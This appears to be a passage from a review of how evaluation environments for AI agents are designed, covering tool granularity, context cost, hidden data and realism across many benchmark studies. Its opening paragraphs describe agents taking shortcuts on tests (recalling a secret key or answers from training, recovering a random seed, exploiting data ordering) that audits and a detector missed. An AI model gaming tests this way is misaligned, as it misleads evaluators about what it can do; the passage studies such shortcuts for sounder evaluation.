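A run record shows what an agent did, but often not how it knew what to do. In a CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key that it hadn't looked up, apparently remembering it from training. The scanners and the human grader all gave this a 1, because it was unclear whether this was a leak or fair use of public knowledge. Three of the hand-labelled Frontier Science runs also contained answers from memory, and HackDetect flagged none of them. In such cases, a rerun on a fresh instance would be more informative than a closer reading of the record.

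Some shortcuts look like good work. The program that used the order of the variables relied on an assumption researchers often make when looking for causes. A judge could recognise the shortcut only with information about how the generator ordered the data. Neither that program nor the agent that recovered a random seed from one observation opened a private file. Shao and colleagues consider such cases rarer than copied answers but harder to detect, so audits may undercount them.

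Records can also leave out what happens inside a tool. An auditor who reads that `mineBlock` found a diamond could mistake a leak for a lucky search. The paired worlds that Yi and colleagues used would distinguish the two.

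## Effects on context length and tool design

Besides preventing shortcuts, designers withhold raw data from agents because there may be too much of it for the model to read.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of words or numbers, and its context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. Suppose a retailer has a table of daily sales for 1,000 products over 365 days. At about 3 tokens an entry, the table takes up about 1.1 million tokens (1,000 × 365 × 3). Leading models can read up to about one million, according to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), so the table wouldn't fit even if the model needed no room for instructions or reasoning. A tool that returned only the ten fastest-growing products and their growth rates would use about 100 tokens.

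A table that fits in the context window can still be expensive. A table of sales for 90 days takes up 270,000 tokens, and the scaffold resends the whole conversation at every step because the model keeps no memory between calls. Providers charge much less for text they have already stored, but they charge for it every time. At the prices that Park and colleagues list for Claude Opus 5.5, storing this table costs about $1.49, and reading it costs another 6 cents at each later step. The table therefore adds about $4.50 to the cost of a run with 50 further steps.

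Park and colleagues found that agents working on coding and document-search tasks later used only 27% of the tokens in their tools' replies. This probably understates how much was useful, because a line counted as used only if the agent later referred to a value in it. That measure would miss a line that an agent read and rightly decided didn't matter.

### Many small calls

Short replies don't keep the context short if the agent needs many of them. Suppose a `get_sales` tool returns the monthly totals for one product, and each call and its reply together take up 150 tokens. An agent that checks all 1,000 products one at a time adds 150,000 tokens to its context. At each step it also rereads all the earlier replies, which average 75,000 tokens. The rereading adds up to 75 million tokens, which cost $16.50, more than three times the cost of putting the 90-day table in the prompt for 50 steps.

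Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real use. Among runs with similar context lengths, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much.

Each call can also fail. If each call succeeds 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 1,000 calls succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. An agent can repeat a call that returns an error, but it may not notice that it asked for the wrong product.

One remedy is to let `get_sales` accept a list of products. Another is to let the agent write a program that makes all the calls and prints only the result. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compared such programs with step-by-step calls on 34 tasks, using three older OpenAI models. The programs used fewer tokens and less time on average, and often needed one turn where the step-by-step agent needed dozens. Their results were similar in quality in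 most settings, but worse on some tasks that required tools from three servers, usually because the program left out a condition that the step-by-step agent could have dealt with when it came up.

Domain operations reveal the same information whether an agent calls them directly or through a program. But a program can make a thousand calls as easily as one, so the environment has to enforce any limit on probes.

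### Three ways to deliver data

| Design | What enters the model's context | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Data in the prompt | All the data, at every step | Everything |
| Data in files, which the agent analyses with code | Whatever its programs print | Everything |
| Data behind domain operations | The replies to its calls | Only what the operations return |

Putting the data in files saves context without withholding anything, because the agent's program can read all 365,000 sales figures and print a single number. Domain operations also save context, but they usually withhold something. The length of a table is a good reason to keep it out of the prompt, but not to hide it from the agent. A designer who hides it anyway should be able to say which part of the reasoning the agent could skip if it had the table.

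Domain operations can also leave almost all the data available to the agent. Müller, Ghazi Vakili and colleagues (2026) built *El Agente Fármaco*, an agent that searches for possible drugs. To test 200 molecules, the agent passes a tool one identifier for the set instead of 200 chemical descriptions. The tool stores the results in a database and returns a short summary, and the agent can query the database for details. If a reply is too long, the system shortens it and tells the agent that it did so.

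Müller and colleagues compared this design with ordinary tool calls and with OpenAI's coding agent Codex on 22 tasks, using the same model, GPT-6 Sol, for all three. Their design got the highest average score from a judge model and had the lowest peak context length, but ordinary tool calls were cheaper and faster. Their design may have cost more and taken longer because it makes extra model calls to set up each tool and because less of its input was cached by the provider. The tasks were also fairly small, and Müller and colleagues expect the design to help more on tasks with thousands of molecules.

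### Retrieval tools or one file

In *GlucoAgent*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried both designs that keep data out of the prompt. Their agent predicts a person's blood glucose 30 to 120 minutes ahead from earlier readings, heart rate, activity and meals. They first gave it six retrieval tools for reading or summarising a chosen period, listing events, showing the readings around a meal, and finding and opening photographs of meals. They then replaced these tools with Python and one data file, which typically covers five and a half days and 22 meals. The file contains nothing recorded after the moment of the forecast, so the agent can read all of it without seeing the answer.

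Both versions used Claude Opus 5 to make the same 1,903 forecasts for nine people. The average error was 22.5 mg/dL when the agent had the file and Python, and about 24.2 when it had the retrieval tools. Chronos-2, a forecasting model that doesn't use a language-model agent, had an average error of 23.5, so the agent was more accurate than Chronos-2 only when it had the file and Python.

With Python, the agent could choose a different analysis for each forecast. Sometimes it looked up how the person had responded to similar meals, and sometimes it fitted a statistical model and tested it on earlier data. The six retrieval tools could only fetch and summarise data. Sun and colleagues conclude that this fixed set of tools limited the agent. In the 576 forecasts they examined closely, the agent with retrieval tools never used all the calls it was allowed, so a shortage of calls doesn't explain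 the result.

They also point out that they tested only one set of tools, and that a better one might do as well as Python. The two versions also had different instructions, and only the one with retrieval tools could look at the photographs. That version couldn't do its own calculations, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having all the data in one file from the benefit of being able to run code. Testing a third version with both the retrieval tools and Python would help to separate them.

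### Tools that do part of the diagnosis

In *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (October 2026), Luo, Gao and colleagues varied how much of the analysis the tools do. RCA stands for root-cause analysis, the search for the origin of a failure. A large website may consist of dozens of small programs, called services, that depend on one another. When one fails, others slow down too, so the service with the most obvious symptoms may not be the cause. The agent has to identify the service where the problem began and which of five types of failure it is.

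The study covers 375 failures that researchers caused deliberately in three test systems. The agent always works on the same measurements, such as memory use and response times, but has different tools. It has either Python alone or some combination of three kinds of tool:

- Six fetching tools return measurements and simple averages.
- Twelve analysis tools look for unusual values, sudden changes and connections between measurements.
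- Six diagnostic tools produce ranked lists of suspects and explanations.

The table gives the results for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus.

| Tools | Right service named first (%) | Right type of failure (%) | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 85.4 | 41.4 | 50,400 | 89 |
| Fetching | 52.7 | 24.3 | 53,700 | 51 |
| Analysis | 68.8 | 44.4 | 142,900 | 53 |
| Diagnostic | 82.8 | 45.6 | 22,800 | 36 |
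| Fetching and diagnostic | 83.6 | 47.6 | 45,000 | 40 |
| Analysis and diagnostic | 78.2 | 48.6 | 79,000 | 40 |
| All three kinds | 78.0 | 49.0 | 95,100 | 49 |

The agent did worst with the fetching tools, as one might expect from the glucose results. The difference was largest on the biggest system, which has 64 services and about 200 measurements per case. On that system, the agent named the right service in 28.3% of runs with the fetching tools and 78.9% with Python. It never considered the right service in 30.1% of the runs with the fetching tools. The agent can compare every measurement in one Python program, but it has to choose what to fetch when it uses the fetching tools.

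Tools that process the data don't necessarily save context. The analysis tools used nearly three times as many tokens as Python.

The diagnostic tools saved the most time and tokens and were almost as accurate as Python. They may well be the best choice for a company that wants its website repaired. But the agent's 82.8% accuracy with these tools is weak evidence of how well the model can diagnose a failure, because the first suspect on the tools' list was correct in more than 80% of runs. The agent replaced a correct first suspect with a wrong answer in 4.2% of runs and corrected a wrong one in only 2.7%, so always choosing the first suspect would have scored slightly higher.

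Adding the analysis tools to the diagnostic ones lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 78.2%. The diagnostic tools still returned the same suspects, but the agent abandoned a correct one in 9.3% of runs. In one case, the login service was responding slowly and a diagnostic tool correctly ranked it first, but an analysis tool ranked a memory reading from the payment service as the most unusual. The agent treated the slow logins as only a symptom and identified the payment service as the cause.

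Whether such evidence helps depends on the system. When the agent switched from the diagnostic tool's suspect to the service with the most unusual readings, it was right 79% of the time in one test system but only 5% in the other two. The same analysis tools helped the agent identify the type of failure in all three systems. These results come from Qwen models and artificial failures, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models or to real failures.

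### How many tools to offer

The tools in the root-cause study differ in how much reasoning they do. Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, instead tried to keep the functions the same and vary only the number of tools they are divided into. One version has 8 to 10 tools that each do one thing, such as reading a sensor. Another has four broader tools, for checking, acting, configuring and analysing. A third has one tool for reading and one for changing things, and the last has a single tool for everything. In the last two versions, the agent specifies the action it wants as an argument in the tool call.

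Nine small models attempted 81 tasks three times with each version, for a total of 8,748 runs. The tasks covered areas such as smart homes, warehouses and farming.

| Number of tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs with no tool call at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. With a single tool, the models had to put every detail into its arguments, and in more than a quarter of runs they answered without calling it.

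The number of tools may not be the only reason the four-tool version did better. Its tasks may also have been shorter. For example, securing a house for the night takes eight calls with the single-purpose tools, five with the one-tool or two-tool version, and three with the four broader tools. One of those four tools sets a whole room to night mode, so it probably does several steps at once.

Stronger models are probably less sensitive to such choices than the models here, the largest of which has 20.9 billion parameters. Park and colleagues gave current OpenAI and Anthropic models 100 programming and command-line tasks, and the models solved about as many with a single command-line tool as with the 18 or 21 tools of the leading coding agents. However, an agent that can type any command can combine functions for itself, while an agent limited to domain operations can't.

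### When the agent reads the wrong file

Putting data in a file makes all of it available to the agent, but the agent may not read it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry and can produce reports more than 800,000 characters long. The agents had to set up and run a simulation, then answer one of 158 multiple-choice questions about the result.

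In one condition, the agent received up to 100,000 characters of the report in the tool's reply. In the other, it received a table of contents and could open any part of the report. The table of contents lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 7.9, although the second difference could be due to chance. It barely changed the overall accuracy of GPT-5.4 and two Claude models.

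An agent might also have run a worse simulation in one condition than in the other. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions, then continued from that point under both conditions. They did this three times. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% of questions correctly when the reply contained the report and 61.8% when it contained the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points.

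The agents often had a second source besides the report, since they could ask the simulator to write selected values to a separate file with more digits. In one question, the report gives a pH of 2.751, the separate file gives 2.75065, and the answer choices include both 2.750 and 2.751. GPT-5.1 read the separate file, cut off the last digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. The three GPT models left the report unopened in 42–60% of runs with the table of contents.

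Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to take the answer from the report did. With the second instruction, they chose the right answer about 99% of the time once they had seen the correct value, and GPT-5.2 recovered its earlier accuracy. Including the report in the reply whenever it was short enough, and using the table of contents only for longer reports, also helped.

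The size of the loss is specific to these questions, because their possible answers often differ only in the last digit. Other comparisons that Zhang and colleagues cite have mixed results. Sen and colleagues (2026) found that delivering search results as files lowered accuracy for nine of ten combinations of model and scaffold. McMillan (2026) found that delivering a database's description as files slightly helped the strongest models and hurt open-weight ones. However, Kate and colleagues (2025) found that long replies make models worse at calling functions.

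A designer should therefore check which files the agent opened before concluding from a wrong answer that it can't do the task.

### Summaries that reveal or hide the answer

Suppose an agent is tested on finding which of 1,000 products will run out first. A tool lists each product's stock and weekly sales, but it returns only the first 50 rows to save context. If the rows are in alphabetical order and the right product is in row 640, the agent doesn't see it. If the designer fixes this by sorting the table by weeks of stock left, the answer is in the first row, and the agent no longer has to work out that it should divide stock by sales.

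A tool designer who is trying to make a short reply useful can give the answer away by accident. It would be better to let the agent search the table or choose how to sort it. If the tool offers only the original columns, the agent still has to decide what to compare.

Averages can also hide useful information. For example, a product might sell 20 units a day for four days, then none for three because it is out of stock. The weekly summary would show average sales of 11.4 units a day, which looks like a fall in demand, and an agent that orders on that basis will soon run out again. The summary could include the number of days without stock, but that would spoil a test of whether the agent suspects a stockout. For such a test, the agent should be able to request the daily figures.

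Luo and colleagues warn that the same problem can occur when a program filters measurements before the agent starts. If the filter removes the measurement that would identify the cause, the agent cannot recover it by reasoning.

A summary can also reveal the answer to a question it doesn't mention. If sales jump to 29 and the tool reports "normal demand, excluding promotions: 20", the agent knows that a promotion caused the jump. The agent no longer has to find the explanation, whether the tool read the promotion dates from hidden state or inferred them from past sales.

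A reply should at least include a notice when something is missing. When a program prints too much, *GlucoAgent* (Sun and colleagues) keeps the beginning and end of the output and inserts a note giving the number of bytes omitted. This helps only if the agent acts on the note, and Petrova and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely ask for the rest of a long reply.

Two simple programs can find many of these faults before the test is released. One copies the tool's first row or suggestion, much as Mylonas and colleagues' programs do in the power-grid test, to show how much of the task the tool does for the agent. The other looks up the necessary facts through the agent's own tools, like Gruenbaum and colleagues' check, and should find them all.

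### When narrow tools help

Narrow tools help most when the model can't write a good analysis itself. Luo and colleagues also tested three smaller Qwen models, and replacing Python with ready-made tools had the opposite effect to the one they found for Qwen3.7-Plus. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model ranked the right service first.

| Model | Python only | Fetching and analysis | All three kinds |
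|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 59.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6 | 49.9 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4 | 64.0 | 78.0 |

The ready-made tools quadrupled the accuracy of the smallest model and lowered that of the strongest. Extra tools can also lower the accuracy of a model that rarely uses them. Qwen3-8B used the diagnostic tools in fewer than 1% of runs, yet its accuracy fell by 13.9 points when they were available. It took more steps and made more malformed calls, probably because its list of tools was longer.

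Tool design also depends on whether the designer can predict what the agent will need. The operations for securing a house are easy to list in advance. But the best way to predict someone's glucose depends on whether they have just eaten and how much history is available, so a short list of tools is likely to leave out something the agent needs.

The choice of tools can change which model looks better. Qwen3-32B scored nearly 25 points higher than Qwen3-8B with Python, but almost 10 points lower with the fetching and analysis tools. A ranking from either version would partly reflect how well each model works with that set of tools.

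The safer version of the stock-ordering task, which keeps the event tape on a separate server, already combines files and domain operations. Letting the agent analyse its past reports with Python also keeps the growing history out of the context, but it favours models that program well, a skill that may have little to do with purchasing. Repeating the test with a simple tool for averages and trends instead of Python would show how much of a low score comes from weak programming.

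## Effects on realism

An analyst planning production for the workshop would type the hours and profits into a short program, run a solver and read off the plan and the dual values. Critics can fairly object that a test measures work nobody does if it denies the agent the data, a programming language and a solver. A low score might then be weak evidence of how useful the agent would be to a company.

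### Leaving the numbers to solvers

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model should never be the source of a number in work on a power grid. Under this rule, a system reports a numerical result only if a trusted tool has computed it and it has passed an explicit check. The language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the outcome. If the check fails, the system makes a limited number of further attempts or reports that it has no answer.

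The main reason to take numbers from a solver rather than from a language model is that the model learns to predict text, and nothing in that training makes its numbers obey the laws of electrical circuits. It writes a wrong voltage as fluently as a right one, so an operator can't tell them apart without running the solver, and then the model's own number has saved no work. An undetected mistake could damage equipment or cause a blackout.

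Rojas and colleagues compared models alone with models that use trusted tools, on the same data. When scheduling electric car charging, the system with a solver found the best schedule, while the model alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered. On this view, a test without a solver measures a skill that a well-designed system never uses.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on optimal power flow, the problem of choosing how much each generator produces so that a grid meets demand at the lowest cost without breaking its limits. The model reads a description of a grid with 14, 30 or 118 buses (connection points) and must return each generator's output and the voltage at each bus without using any tools.

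The models met about 55–60% of the constraints, which probably doesn't amount to partial success. Roughly 40% of the constraints require the power at a bus to balance, given the voltages across the grid. The others only require a voltage or a generator's output to stay within a stated range. A program that always answered with the middle of each range would meet all the range constraints and score about 60% without optimising anything. On the smallest grid, one DeepSeek model met 100% of the generator limits, 98.7% of the voltage limits and 7.5% of the power-balance constraints. After training that rewarded it for meeting constraints, it met 6.25% of the power-balance constraints.

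These models had only 8 or 32 billion parameters, and current ones may do much better. But the usual method for solving the problem repeats a long matrix calculation many times, and a small rounding error in one round carries into the next. Most human engineers would also fail at this without a computer.

Bernier and colleagues test whether a model can do the computation itself, while Rojas and colleagues test whether a model and a solver together produce correct results. A good engineer would fail the first test and pass the second. Conversely, a model that could calculate power flows unaided might still choose the wrong study to run.

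A solver also leaves the agent some hard work. In another case study by Rojas and colleagues, an agent had to repair grids that broke their limits after equipment failed. With trusted tools to do the calculations, it repaired 17 of 39 cases. The agent still had to decide what to change, and designers who withhold a solver's plan usually want to measure this kind of judgement. They can let the agent check any plan exactly and withhold only the search for the best one, so that it doesn't have to do the arithmetic by hand.

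### Benchmarks that include the data and a solver

Some designers largely accept the objection and give agents most of what an analyst would have. Examples are *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark on which *VERAS* ran, and *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which turned paid consulting projects into tests. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas and colleagues), a search for the most harmful pairs of power-line failures, is somewhat more restrictive.

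| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| ORAgentBench | A brief, data files, Python and the solver SCIP | The grader and reference solution; in tasks with several steps, later events |
| OR-License | The client's brief, all input files and a coding program | The grader and the experts' solutions; other facts from the client until the agent asks |
| PowerAgentBench-SS | The grid data and six tools, including 80 exact checks | The grader and the true severity of all 1,035 pairs |

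ORAgentBench has 107 tasks. The agent has 45 minutes to write a program, which can then run for up to five minutes to produce a plan. In tasks with several steps, the agent commits to a plan, learns of a new event and has to replan while some of its earlier decisions remain fixed. If its plan at any step is impossible, the agent fails the whole task. A real planner wouldn't know the later events either, so hiding them doesn't make the tasks less realistic.

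OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, passing 35.5% of all tasks and 20.6% of the hard ones. Newer models have since replaced all those tested. About 57% of GPT-5.4's plans were feasible, but many of these missed the quality threshold, which can be very strict. For example, if the reference solution costs $100,000 and no plan can cost less than $99,000, a plan must cost less than $100,200 to pass. Many companies would accept a plan that cost $100,500, so the pass rate probably understates how useful the agents were.

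Such tasks can still be hard when an agent has data and a solver. Li and colleagues attribute 54.8% of the failures to modelling errors, such as leaving out a business rule. *VERAS* describes an agent that had to schedule 36 operations in a hospital with one robotic scope. Neither the agent's program nor the check it had written accounted for the operating rooms sharing the scope, so the schedule passed the check but was impossible to carry out. With additional checks based on the task's text, *VERAS* raised GPT-5.4's pass rate to 43.0%, although its developers had also used results from this benchmark to improve their system.

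The 31 tasks in OR-License come from projects worth $3.68 million in total. An agent's plan gets a score relative to the human experts' solution that the client accepted, or 0 if it breaks a constraint. In the main comparison of 11 models, xAI's Grok 4.6 averaged 0.87, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.85 and Claude Opus 5 0.77. The experts score 1 by definition, which favours them because the baseline excludes any failed attempts.

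Almost all the differences between models came from infeasible plans. Grok 4.6 produced feasible plans in 88.4% of runs, and the weakest model did so in 45.2%. When plans were feasible, every model averaged between 96.9% and 101.0% of the quality of the experts' plans. These averages cover different tasks for different models, so they don't show that all the models optimise equally well. When agents have data and coding tools, they seem to have more trouble meeting all the client's requirements than optimising within them.

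PowerAgentBench-SS gives its agents no programming language, although an engineer could write a short program to check every pair on a grid this small. The simulation also ignores voltage limits, so an engineer couldn't rely on its results to call a real grid secure.

According to Mylonas and colleagues, the agents differed in how they worked as well as in how many of the worst pairs they found. Some repeated checks they had already made, left part of their budget unused or didn't submit a report. A missing report counts as an empty one, however good the search was. An engineer would also need to avoid these failures, and a test that looked only at the answers would not detect them.

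Another problem is that the agent's report has room for only 20 pairs. The benchmark classifies 52 pairs as dangerous and measures how many are missing from the report, so even a perfect agent misses 62% of them. An engineer who found 52 dangerous pairs would presumably report them all.

### Facts that colleagues hold

Defenders of withholding can argue that practising analysts don't have all the data either. A colleague may know an unwritten rule, a machine may have broken that morning, and the quality of a delivery may be unknown until someone measures it. Withholding such facts makes a test more realistic, provided the agent can get them the way an analyst would.

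In OR-License, the agent can question a simulated client at any time and gets at most three new facts per question. A language model picks the relevant facts from a fixed list, an ordinary program checks which of them the agent may have, and another language model writes the reply. The client knows the business but doesn't help with the mathematics. Agents asked questions throughout their work, and a larger share of the problems they raised was resolved at some of the later stages. If the agents had been given every fact at the start, the evaluation would not have shown this part of the job.

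*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent asks for missing requirements before it builds a model. Ge and colleagues removed 178 requirements from 100 complete optimisation problems but left all the numbers visible. For example, a request may list a courier's stops without saying whether the courier has to return to the start. They removed only facts that the visible text doesn't imply. An agent can infer that a factory with 15,000 production hours can't use more, but it can't tell from a demand for 1,000 units whether the factory has to meet the demand on time or may deliver some units late.

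A simulated user answers only the question asked. Ge and colleagues found that strong agents often began modelling without important requirements, or filled the gaps with unstated assumptions. When questions offered a choice of answers, an agent that kept a list of unresolved gaps before deciding whether to ask another question recovered far more of the requirements. With open questions, it did about as well as strong existing methods.

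A requirement can change the mathematical model without changing the best decision. For example, a rule that the workshop may make at most ten tables adds a constraint, but the best plan makes only six, so an agent can find that plan without asking about the rule.

*From Questions to Decisions* therefore uses a solver to find out which hidden facts matter. Each of its 43 planning tasks gives the agent a request and incomplete records, while an operator holds several facts about today. A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. The benchmark measures the value of a fact by its regret:

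regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

This is the loss that the safest plan may still incur if the agent doesn't know whether the fact is true.

Suppose the workshop's records list the usual 12 hours of polishing, but a machine may be broken today, which would leave only 6. With 12 hours, the best plan is 2 chairs and 6 tables, which earns 36. With 6 hours, that plan is impossible, and the best is 4 chairs and 3 tables, which earns 27. An agent that can't ask should choose the second plan, because it is possible either way. If the machine works, the agent has given up 9 of a possible 36, so the regret is 0.25.

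Suppose the polishing machine is fine, but upholstery may have lost half its 4 hours. The best plan uses only 2 of them, so the regret is 0 and the agent needn't ask. But if polishing has also lost half its hours, the best plan needs all 4 hours of upholstery, and asking about upholstery becomes important. The benchmark therefore calculates each regret twice, once for an agent that knows only the records and once for an agent that knows every other hidden fact.

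This calculation is better than checking whether a fact changes the best profit, because a fact can change the profit without changing the best decision. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so an agent gains nothing by asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it can help.

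Many of the facts that matter have a twin, which is a similar fact about something else and has zero regret in both calculations. In a ride-planning task, for instance, both vehicles have to return early, but only the first vehicle's early return changes the best plan. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about the first vehicle more often than the second.

The four leading models tested did this only slightly, discovering 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. When they had to ask for the facts, their first plans were infeasible in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the first message contained every fact. The models could evidently solve most of the problems once they had the facts.

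These failure rates may be higher than in an office, because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Has anything changed today?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real colleague would probably mention the broken machine. In other ways, however, real people are less helpful than simulated ones. In 79 sessions with 19 participants, 43% of the participants' replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated operator's replies. The researchers used these sessions to make their simulated operator behave more like the participants.

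### Writing code or using prepared tools

People may not know what they want until they see a proposal. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) studied this with a simplified version of a real problem in San Francisco. An agent had to assign one of three start times to each of ten schools. Language models played 436 parents, principals and other people with an interest in the schedule. Each had a private formula for scoring schedules but was supposed to talk like an ordinary person, such as by complaining that early mornings are hard for families.

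An agent that could reply only once found the best schedule for 16.7% of these simulated people, while a full conversation raised this to 65.1%. Instructing the simulated people to share everything in their first message raised the one-reply result only to 26.3%.

Drossman and colleagues also compared four designs for the agent, all with GPT-4.1.

| What the agent works with | Average score | Best schedule found |
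|---|---|---|
| Python, with no prior information about the schools | 0.81 | 31.4% |
| Code added to a prepared model, with raw solver output | 0.84 | 50.2% |
| The same, with the output as a readable schedule | 0.88 | 54.8% |
| Four prepared tools, with a readable schedule | 0.93 | 65.1% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison between code and tools, because both agents have the same solver, school data and readable output. The tools let an agent fix or forbid a start time, reweight or cap an objective, or remove a constraint, but they don't let it break the model. In one conversation, an agent that wrote code proposed leaving some schools without a start time, and the principal agreed without realising that this made the schedule useless.

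Restricting an agent to a few operations can be realistic. A school district might well prefer an agent that can't rewrite the model, and a test of that agent should have the same restriction. But the tools also contain the designers' knowledge of the problem, so the 65.1% figure is good evidence of how the agent and tools perform together, but weaker evidence that GPT-4.1 can build a scheduling model.

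The advantage of prepared tools may shrink as models improve. With GPT-5, the agent with tools found the best schedule in 63.3% of conversations, and the agent with only Python did so in 44.7%. The gap of 18.6 points is down from 33.7 with GPT-4.1, but it also includes the effect of the prepared information. Drossman and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5 did when it wrote code with the same information as the agent with tools. In the root-cause tests, the strongest model named the right service more often with Python than with any set of prepared tools, so the result for schools may not apply elsewhere.

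### Two claims about the same agent

Suppose the electronics importer wants to know whether an agent can run its purchasing desk more cheaply than its staff do, and a researcher wants to know whether the same agent can tell from noisy weekly reports if a jump in demand will last. They need different versions of the stock-ordering task.

| Information or tool | For the importer | For the researcher |
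|---|---|---|
| This run's weekly reports | Given | Given |
| Sales and shipping records from past years | Given | Withheld |
| The importer's planning software | Given | Withheld |
| Python | Given, if the agent will have it at work | Replaced by a calculator |
| A marketing colleague who knows about promotions | Answers if asked | Absent |
| Future demand and the reference policy's orders | Withheld | Withheld |

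The importer and the researcher need different versions of the environment. A sensible purchasing manager who saw sales jump from 20 to 29 would ask the marketing colleague whether the company was running a promotion. An agent that asks is doing its job well, so the importer's version should allow it. But the answer would settle the question the researcher wants the agent to work out.

The importer should also compare the agent's costs with what its staff would have spent in the same weeks, using the same information. Scoring well against a crude ordering rule wouldn't show that the agent should replace anyone. The agent will need to read long sales records at work, so the test should include records of the same length, even if this makes each run more expensive.

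The researcher's version is less realistic, but its result could still matter to the importer. Planning software relies on assumptions, such as that demand will resemble last year's, and someone has to notice when they no longer hold. An agent that can't interpret a jump in sales by itself may accept whatever order the software suggests. However, none of these studies tests whether agents that reason better without software are also better at catching its mistakes.

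The importer could test the agent more directly by giving it software with a known fault, such as treating a four-week promotion as a permanent rise in demand. If the agent overrode only the bad orders, that would be better evidence than a score from a test without software. The records would have to show why the agent overrode an order, because an agent that distrusted all software might catch the same fault.

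### Reporting an open and a restricted version

Designers who don't want to choose can run both versions and report both scores. Suppose two agents get the following results on the stock-ordering task.

| Agent | With planning software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The importer should prefer agent A if the software will be available and reliable, while the researcher would conclude that agent B is better at reasoning from the weekly reports. Either score alone would give the importer or the researcher the wrong ranking.

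A second version also helps when agents all score about the same on the first. If every agent calls a solver correctly and gets the best charging schedule, a version without the solver may reveal differences. Conversely, nearly all the models in the power-flow tests by Bernier and colleagues scored about 55–60% without tools, so a version with a solver would have been more informative.

Several studies already include such pairs. Rojas and colleagues ran their tasks with and without trusted tools, and *From Questions to Decisions* compares plans made with all the facts to plans made after asking for them. The three forms of each problem in VHD-Play also separate the effect of hidden data from the effect of acting over many steps.

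The open and restricted versions should differ in only one thing. If the open version adds planning software, past records and a helpful colleague, evaluators can't tell which of them raised the score. The agent also must not carry notes from the open version into the restricted one.

Even then, a small difference can have two explanations. An agent that scores 0.30 in both versions may reason so poorly that the software can't help it, or it may never have opened the software. The designer can check the run records and, if necessary, add a third run with instructions to use the software. A designer with a small budget could run the restricted version on a random sample of the instances and compare the two scores on that sample only.
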